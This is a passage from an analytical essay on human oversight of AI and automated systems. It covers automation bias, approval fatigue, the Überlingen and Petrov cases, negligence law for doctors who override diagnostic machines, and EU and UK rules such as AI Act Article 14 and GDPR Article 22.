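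In the strong form of deference to a machine, a person follows it despite seeing contrary evidence. In one experiment, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of 560 estimates, they replaced their own assessment with a conflicting one from the AI. This improved 29 estimates and made 38 worse.

Deferring to AI can improve accuracy overall while introducing some new errors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered 736 questions before and after seeing an AI's answers. They corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 (about 4%) of their right ones. Overall, their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

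Strong automation bias creates a problem for defenders of deference, who want people to follow a better machine even when their own judgement disagrees. The pathologists who abandoned their own estimates did just that. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deference can be rational when a machine greatly outperforms people on a task they can't check, but object to it when a person has good evidence that the machine is wrong. They imagine a loan officer who knows that an AI's training data included few people with gig-economy incomes. He thinks an applicant with such an income is probably creditworthy, but rejects her because the AI rates her as high-risk.

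The bank officer has noticed a decisive fact that the AI didn't account for, and ignored it. A bank that trains its staff to defer to the AI can't also count on them to catch the AI's mistakes.

Better machines can make people less careful. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites an experiment in which recruiters with a high-quality AI were less careful in reading applications and made worse choices than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. It also reports that radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when they received wrong suggestions about mammograms that supposedly came from an AI. Experience reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it.

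People can also trust machines too little. After seeing an algorithm make a mistake, they often stop using it even when it still outperforms them, a tendency called algorithm aversion. People may also misjudge which cases call for trust, so this tendency doesn't simply cancel out automation bias. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) describes research in which people relied too much on algorithms when their own information was valuable, and too little when it wasn't. In a study cited by *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations. Monitors who intervene this way miss errors worth correcting and make worse decisions in cases that were fine.

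### Lost attention and lost skill

Supervisors also stop paying attention. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that even a highly motivated person can't stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. During the 2003 Iraq War, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. *Human control of AI systems* (Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo, 2024) quotes the US Army's admission that Patriot operators "commonly lose situational awareness of air tracks". The operators had the authority to intervene, but they often didn't know enough about what was in the sky to use it well.

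An AI agent produces more plans, messages and code than its user can read, and keeps asking for permission to continue. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which users keep approving requests but stop looking at them closely. Users might review requests more carefully if the agent asked less often.

People who leave a task to a machine also get out of practice. Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that operators lose the skills they need to take over, yet have to take over in the hardest situations. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The autopilot switched itself off, so the pilots faced an unfamiliar emergency with no working autopilot to overrule. They pulled the nose up until the plane stalled and never recovered, and all 228 people on board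 died.

The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* asks how long a lawyer who only reviews AI-drafted contracts would remain able to notice a strategically important omission. It recommends that professionals regularly work without AI, as pilots must sometimes fly without the autopilot. This makes sense in a hospital or a law firm, where an employer can organise the practice. It would be harder to justify for passengers in driverless cars, who would have to practise by driving on public roads, which the car does more safely.

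### When supervision works

Human factors research, which studies how people work with machines, suggests that supervision is most dangerous when a machine is so reliable that people stop watching it but still makes serious errors that need catching. People stay alert with an unreliable machine because it keeps making mistakes. With a nearly perfect one, it hardly matters whether they are alert.

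Many certified machines will be in this middle range, like the car in the earlier example that still had 15 serious-injury crashes. Inattentive passengers in that car would be no worse off than if it had no steering wheel, as long as they left the wheel alone. The danger is that a manufacturer might release a less safe car because it expects passengers to catch the errors.

Designers have three main ways to avoid the problem. They can wait until the machine is so reliable that it needs no supervisor. They can use a plainly imperfect machine as an aid, so that people keep making the decision. Or they can divide the task so that each part goes to the person or the machine, whichever does it better, and nobody has to sit and watch.

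New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation, which pays for the treatment of injuries, chose the third approach for a system it planned to introduce in 2018. The corporation receives about two million claims a year and accepts about 96% of them. The software would approve simple claims, such as one for stitching a cut, and pass the rest to staff, but it couldn't reject any. Staff would therefore spend their time on difficult claims instead of watching a computer approve easy ones, and no claimant would lose money because a bored supervisor had missed an error.

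Dividing the work looks promising in the experiments too. In *AutoAnalysis*, people and AI did better together when each handled a different part of the task, though this could reflect other differences between the studies. Driverless cars that request help from remote staff already do something similar. But this approach only works if the machine detects that it needs help, which a car won't do if it mistakes a truck for the sky.

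Where people must still supervise, managers can keep them alert by planting deliberate errors in the work they check. Holding people accountable for their accuracy may also reduce automation bias. Adding a second supervisor helps less than expected, because people tend to make less effort when someone else is doing the same job.

People can also oversee a machine more slowly. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting one report, from systemic oversight, in which people look for patterns across many cases and then retrain or redesign the system. Systemic oversight avoids much of the danger of overrides. An engineer who studies a month of near misses by driverless cars has time to think and more than one case to judge by. If she suspects a fault that isn't there, she usually wastes some work but doesn't cause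 a crash. However, she can't intervene when a car is about to hit a cyclist.

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, criticize companies and officials for using the phrase "human in the loop" to make a system sound safe without showing that the human improves anything. A regulator could ask for that evidence. The deliberate errors used to keep supervisors alert would also show how many real errors they are likely to catch. After each override, the manufacturer could simulate what the machine would have done without it. With enough cases, the regulator could estimate the terms in the condition for useful overrides and decide whether the approved machine should allow them.

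### Überlingen and Petrov

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a DHL cargo plane were on course to collide near Überlingen in southern Germany. The air traffic controller in Zurich, who was covering two workstations alone, noticed late and told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, the planes' collision-avoidance systems, which coordinate with each other, instructed the Russian crew to climb and the cargo crew to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller and the cargo crew followed its system's instruction, so both planes descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

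If the Russian crew had followed their system's advice, the planes would almost certainly have missed each other. The controller couldn't see what the two planes' systems had advised, so he overruled them without knowing it. Overriding one system was especially dangerous because the other's advice was based on both crews complying.

German investigators found that the rules on the collision-avoidance system were incomplete and partly contradictory, so the pilots had no clear instruction to follow it over a controller. International rules now tell pilots to follow the system even if a controller says otherwise, and let them override it only if following it would endanger the plane.

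The best-known case in favor of human overrides is that of the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov. On 26 September 1983, a satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. He also knew that the system was new, and ground radar hadn't confirmed the launches. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missiles.

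Petrov had information that the satellite system didn't use. According to the Carnegie Council commentary, he also had 30 minutes to think, while the Russian pilots had less than a minute. The risks he faced were very unequal, since believing a false alarm could have started a nuclear war.

Petrov's case doesn't show that people generally judge such warnings well. Real nuclear attacks are so rare that nearly every warning of one will be false, so an officer who dismissed every warning without thinking would also have been right that night. Petrov also wasn't overruling a machine certified as superior, because nobody had shown that the satellite system was better than officers like him at telling an attack from a malfunction.

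People should have followed the machine at Überlingen, while Petrov was right not to. People remember these cases because so many died in the first and could have died in the second. Neither case shows how often pilots or officers overrule a machine that is right or catch one that is wrong, and a policy on overrides has to depend on those rates.

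## What the law asks of people who use better machines

A doctor who disagrees with a certified diagnostic system knows that a court may later examine her choice, and the law gives her conflicting guidance. Negligence law makes people pay for harm they cause through carelessness, so she can be liable for overruling a machine with a better record than hers. But European AI legislation will require that somebody be able to overrule it.

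### How a better machine becomes the standard of care

To win a negligence claim, a patient must show that the doctor fell below the standard of care and that this caused the injury. The standard is the level of care that the law requires from a reasonably competent member of the profession, and it rises as better tools become available. A competent doctor in 1890 diagnosed broken bones by touch alone, but a doctor who did so today in a hospital with an X-ray machine would be negligent.

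American courts have sometimes held people liable for not taking a precaution that was not yet standard in their field. In 1928, two tugboats lost the coal barges they were towing in a storm off New Jersey. The tugs had no working radios, so their crews missed weather reports that would have sent them into harbour. Few tug owners supplied radios, but an appeal court held the owner liable anyway. The judge, Learned Hand, wrote that a whole trade could be too slow to adopt a useful device. Courts usually give more weight to custom in medicine, but in 1974 the Supreme Court of Washington State found eye doctors negligent for not giving a young patient a simple glaucoma test, even though the profession didn't routinely test people under 40.

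Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau predict in *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019) that diagnostic machines will raise the standard of care too. (Kerr also co-wrote the argument for handing decisions to expert robots.) First, researchers show that a machine diagnoses some disease better than doctors do. Then a doctor working without the machine misses the disease, and the patient's lawyer argues that the machine would probably have found it. Once courts accept this argument, hospitals and doctors who don't use the machine fall below the standard, and can be liable whenever their own diagnosis is wrong.

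If a machine does significantly better on its own than a doctor does, Froomkin and colleagues write, a doctor who overrides it takes "a terrible malpractice risk". A hospital's lawyers would therefore advise doctors against overrides, which could disappear from the hospital without any legislature banning them.

A court might apply the argument for deference, but it would then be assuming that a machine that is better on average was also the better choice for the patient in the case. Courts are also likely to get a distorted view of overrides. A patient has no reason to sue when her doctor overrules the machine and saves her life, so judges will mostly see the overrides that failed.

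### Why keep a doctor involved?

Froomkin and colleagues don't want malpractice law to push doctors out of diagnosis. They accept that a doctor who overrules a very good machine may make things worse for the patient in front of her. But they worry about what happens to the machine later, in what they call a "diagnostic monoculture", where everyone relies on the same mechanised way of diagnosing a disease.

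Suppose a machine consistently mistakes a rare liver disease for a common one. Doctors treat the patients for the common disease, hospitals record the machine's diagnosis, and engineers use those records to train the next version. Since nobody has recorded the correct diagnosis, the new version learns the same mistake. If a second machine chose the treatment, the mistake would be even harder to find, because patients with the same symptoms would all get the same drugs and nobody would see how they fared on different ones. Hospitals would also train fewer specialists, so fewer people could notice the problem or label data from new kinds of scanner.

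They consider remedies including control groups, competing AI systems and a tax to support a corps of expert radiologists. They favour changing the standard of care to require meaningful participation by a doctor. A hospital that left diagnosis entirely to the machine would then fall below the standard, however good the machine was. They admit this would be expensive, since the hospital would have to pay for both the machine and the doctors.

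The larger burden may fall on patients. If keeping doctors involved mainly protects future patients, today's patients bear the risk of a wrong override for other people's benefit. Froomkin and colleagues recognise this conflict and say that new rules must balance the two interests. A hospital could reduce the conflict by having doctors diagnose a random sample of patients without seeing the machine's answer, and ordering further tests whenever the two disagreed. The doctors would keep their skills and produce independent data, and no patient's treatment would depend on a doctor's unaided opinion. This wouldn't work in emergencies, when there is no time for further tests.

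### Judging people by the machine's standard

The law professor Ryan Abbott welcomes the pressure to automate. His paper *The Reasonable Computer* (2018) proposes that manufacturers who can show their machine is safer than a reasonable person should be liable only if the machine behaved negligently. Manufacturers can currently be liable for defective products even if they took all reasonable care, so this change would reward them for building safer machines.

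Abbott then proposes that once machines are safer than people and it is practical to use them, courts should judge people by what a machine would have done. Suppose a child runs into the road 25 metres ahead of a car travelling at 30 miles per hour. The car needs about 14 metres to stop once the brakes are on. A machine that reacts in half a second travels 7 metres before braking and stops with 4 metres to spare. A careful driver who takes a second and a half to react travels 20 metres before braking and hits the child. She may have done nothing wrong under the ordinary standard, but she is liable under Abbott's.

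Abbott accepts that people's best efforts would eventually not be enough to avoid liability. The law already treats learner drivers this way, holding them to the standard of a competent driver however hard they try. But most learners can eventually reach that standard, whereas nobody can learn to react as fast as the machine. Eidenmüller feared that this rise in the standard would make insurance too expensive for most drivers.

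Higher premiums might be a fair price for driving. Abbott's rule would compensate the child's family, which the ordinary standard might not do, and it would leave people legally free to drive, unlike a ban. But a finding of negligence normally implies that somebody was careless, and this driver wasn't. No-fault insurance would compensate the family without implying that she was. Abbott's rule would be harder to defend if it were applied to doctors, because a patient with an unusual condition may need a doctor who is willing to disagree with the machine.

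### Why a better average may not create a duty

English law protects doctors more than Froomkin and colleagues expect American law to. Under a test from a 1957 case, *Bolam*, a doctor isn't negligent if she follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts. In a 1997 case, *Bolitho*, the House of Lords added that the opinion must have a logical basis. An English court therefore considers whether the doctor's choice was reasonable, and more than one choice may be reasonable.

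Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, concludes that a machine's better average doesn't by itself oblige a doctor to use it or follow it. A machine that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform a particular doctor. To show that a doctor was negligent in not deferring to the machine, a patient would need evidence that its superiority was decisive for that doctor and that patient, and such evidence is rarely available. A machine can also improve results overall while making them worse for patients underrepresented in its training data, such as those with rare conditions. A duty to follow the machine because of its better average would harm those patients to benefit the majority.

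Berz does think a duty could arise under certain conditions. The machine would need regulatory approval and the endorsement of a respected medical institution, such as England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service on treatments and technology. The doctor would need to know the machine's limits in advance and be able to understand in clinical terms why it made a particular recommendation. If all these conditions were met, a doctor who didn't use the machine would have to explain why, and unease alone wouldn't be a good enough reason.

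For Berz, a safety certificate isn't enough. The approval that medical devices now need allows a doctor to use a machine but doesn't require her to rely on it. A certificate stating that the machine diagnoses better than doctors would be stronger evidence than ordinary approval, but it wouldn't settle whether the machine suited her patient.

Berz's demand for an intelligible explanation is more debatable. Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing exactly how they work, because trials have shown that they work. Berz replies that drug trials meet clear standards, while the tests for medical AI are less developed. That reason would disappear if AI systems had to pass equally good trials. A better reason for demanding explanations is that they can help a doctor notice that the machine doesn't suit a particular patient. If a machine diagnoses a tumour from a shadow that the doctor knows is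 a surgical clip, she has good grounds to overrule it, however well it did in trials.

Berz may disagree with Froomkin and colleagues mainly about timing. Both think the law could one day require doctors to use a better machine. Froomkin and colleagues expect that requirement once the machine is demonstrably superior, whereas Berz would wait until medical institutions had endorsed it and doctors could question its answers.

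### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include many medical devices and systems used for hiring or credit scoring. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's amended text, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it, interpret its output and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to "disregard, override or reverse" its output in any particular situation, and to stop it safely. For some uses of remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exceptions for police and border control.

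Article 14 makes no exception for a machine that is better than its overseers. But its stated aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and it requires that overseers be given their powers only "as appropriate and proportionate". This wording leaves room for a manufacturer with strong evidence that overrides injure more patients than they save to argue that a power to override isn't appropriate for its machine. It also leaves room for a regulator to reply that the legislature expressly listed that power.

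This dispute won't reach the courts soon, because Article 14 doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets the article's start date at 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and at 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Legislators postponed it partly because the technical standards weren't ready. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* confirms that the later date applies to medical devices. Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply can remain exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

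The amendments could also narrow the duty of oversight. According to the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the Commission can limit requirements such as Article 14 where the law on a product already gives equal or better protection. Driverless cars come under separate vehicle legislation, so Article 14 doesn't apply to them directly, but the Commission must take the article's requirements into account when it writes new rules for cars.

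Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that a machine makes alone, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A bank, for example, can't normally let software alone reject a mortgage application. Exceptions apply where the decision is necessary for a contract, legislation authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Article 22 applies even if the software judges applicants better than any banker, so it comes close to the right to a human decision that some philosophers defend.

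In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on how Article 22 applies to the German credit agency SCHUFA, which scores how likely people are to repay loans. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to grant a loan. A bank therefore can't necessarily avoid Article 22 by employing somebody who nearly always follows the score.

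The European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 in November 2025. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objects that this would abandon the general ban and make automated decisions easier. An early compromise draft from the Council, which represents the member states' governments, left Article 22's structure alone, and the digital-rights network EDRi welcomed this in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council agreed its position on the wider package of data rules on 21 October 2026. White reported the next day, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, that negotiations couldn't start until the European Parliament agreed its own position. The existing Article 22 remains in force until the two institutions agree on a new law.

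The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Britain's version of Article 22 with looser rules, which took full effect on 5 February 2026. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". A company can now let a machine make most of its significant decisions about people on its own, as long as it tells them about the decisions and lets them contest the result and obtain human intervention. The stricter rules still apply to decisions that use sensitive data, including health data.

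The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement". For the intelligence services it uses a weaker test, under which a human only needs to have had an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the decision. Someone who could have overruled the machine but never looked at the case would pass the weaker test, though they would probably fail the stricter one.

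### Taking liability off the passenger

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 takes nearly the opposite approach to Article 14. It requires a self-driving car to be safe enough to need no human overseer, by the standard of a careful and competent human driver. While an approved car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat, called the user-in-charge, can't be prosecuted for the way it drives, even if it speeds or runs a red light. She is still responsible for things like insurance and making sure that children wear seat belts.

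Responsibility for the driving passes to a company, usually the manufacturer, which regulators can fine. The company and its senior managers can commit a crime by hiding safety information from the authorities or giving them false information. An earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, makes the insurer compensate people injured when an insured car crashes while driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. In 2025, the government said it expected the 2024 Act to be fully in force in the second half of 2027.

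The Act lets the user-in-charge take over the driving but encourages her to leave it to the system, because that is legally safer for her. If she switches the system off and takes the wheel, she becomes an ordinary driver and loses her protection. Even if she has an excellent reason, such as a flooded road ahead, she is legally responsible for her driving from then on.

### Rules that assume people can do the job

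Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, has raised a serious objection to Article 14 and similar rules. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. He argues that they require people to judge an algorithm's advice reliably and correct its mistakes, which people generally can't do. The experiments on overrides mostly support him.

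Green thinks this makes the policies worse than useless. An official who wants to buy a flawed algorithm can make the purchase look acceptable by promising that a human will check every decision, although the human will probably miss many of the mistakes. When something goes wrong, the agency can blame the person who was checking.

Telling people about automation bias may not help much either. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the law for concentrating on providers of AI systems, because the bias also depends on the context in which people use the systems. For example, a provider that puts a warning on the screen still can't stop a hospital from giving a radiologist 200 scans to check in one morning.

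The radiologist then risks becoming what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the operator absorbs the blame to protect the reputation of the technology and its makers. After the crash of Air France Flight 447, one of Elish's examples, public attention focused more on the pilots' errors than on how automation had left them poorly prepared for the emergency.

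A later criminal case shows how this can happen on the road. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her more than five seconds before the crash, but its software never identified her as a pedestrian. Rafaela Vasquez, whose job was to watch the road and intervene if necessary, had been looking at her phone. Federal investigators blamed her inattention, but also criticised Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about people's known tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

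Vasquez neglected her job, so she wasn't simply a scapegoat. But Uber designed a job that people are known to do badly, and could have foreseen that an operator would sometimes look away. It is hard to see why only she should face a criminal penalty.

The best reply to Green is that Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a system "effectively". If tests show that radiologists can't spot a machine's mistakes under normal working conditions, then giving a radiologist an override button doesn't satisfy the requirement. Read this way, the law makes the provider responsible for designing a system that people can oversee, rather than assuming that they can. Another article of the AI Act requires the organisation using the system to give overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support, which should rule out expecting a radiologist to check 200 scans in a morning.

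Green's objection is also weaker against Article 22 of the GDPR, because a person who contests a decision usually has a reason to think it is wrong. If a bank's software rejects a woman's loan application, she can tell the bank that the software confused her with someone with the same name. The employee who reviews her case doesn't have to stay alert through thousands of correct decisions, and may have information that the software lacked.

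This reply to Green works only if regulators enforce the word "effectively" in Article 14. If they accept a training certificate and a stop button as proof of oversight, he will have been right. Green proposes that agencies should have to produce evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm, and then submit the plan to democratic review. Regulators could apply Article 14 by demanding the same evidence.

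### One doctor, two mistakes

Suppose a hospital in England uses a system that looks for brain tumours in scans. An authority has certified that it finds them more reliably than radiologists do, and NICE recommends it.

The system reports a tumour in one patient's scan. The radiologist decides it is a harmless cyst and sends him home. She is wrong, and by the time another hospital finds the tumour, surgeons can't remove it.

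According to Berz, the radiologist isn't negligent merely for departing from the recommendation, but a court will expect a good explanation. For example, she might have recorded that the patient had a metal implant and that the system's instructions warned of false alarms near metal. Her decision could then be reasonable even though it turned out badly. If she had only a feeling that the machine was wrong, a court would probably find her negligent. The patient would still have to prove that earlier treatment would probably have prevented the harm. Under the standard that Froomkin and colleagues predict, her position would be worse, because the patient's lawyer could point to the machine's better record.

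If the hospital were in Dublin and the AI Act's rules for medical devices already applied, the radiologist would have had a legally protected power to overrule the system, and the provider would have had to give her an override. That power wouldn't protect her from a negligence claim, so her own lawyer might have advised her never to use it. The two rules are consistent, since the law also lets people steer their cars and holds them liable for steering badly.

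A month later, the system finds nothing in another patient's scan. Because of what happened last time, the same radiologist orders no further tests. The system has missed a tumour, and the delay in diagnosis causes permanent damage.

This time she has a stronger defence. Berz considers a very similar case and concludes that a doctor who relies on a system that NICE has endorsed is, at first sight, acting reasonably. The defence could still fail if the patient had seizures that the scan didn't explain, if the patient belonged to a group on which nobody had tested the system, or if the system highlighted a part of the image that didn't fit its conclusion. When a mistake could kill the patient and the machine gives no intelligible reason for its answer, Berz thinks the doctor may have to investigate further.

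The hospital's records matter in both cases. The AI Act will require hospitals to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. Berz argues that if a hospital loses records it was required to keep, a court may draw conclusions against it, so that the hospital doesn't benefit from the machine being hard to understand. The second patient might also have a claim under data protection law if the radiologist simply approved whatever the system reported. A court could then find that the machine alone had made a decision using health data, and both the EU and Britain keep strict rules for such decisions.

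Either patient might sue someone other than the radiologist. The hospital may be liable for her mistakes, and the manufacturer for a defective product. New EU rules that take effect on 9 December 2026 expressly treat software as a product, which should make claims against manufacturers easier in Dublin. These claims make the radiologist less likely to become a moral crumple zone, but they don't remove the difference between her two defences.

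That difference could harm patients. Suppose the radiologist disagrees with the system about ten patients and has unusually good evidence in each case, so that she is right about nine of them. If she overrules the system every time, she saves nine patients and harms one, who may sue her. If she follows it every time, she saves one and harms nine, but none of the nine can successfully sue her if courts treat following the system as a complete defence. Such a defence would make following the system legally safer for her, even though it harms more patients.

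Berz's approach reduces this danger because it doesn't treat following the machine as a complete defence. A radiologist who ignored strong evidence that the machine was wrong could be liable to the nine patients too. To apply the rule fairly, a court would have to judge her by the evidence she had at the time, including the machine's record, and try to ignore what it now knows about who was right.
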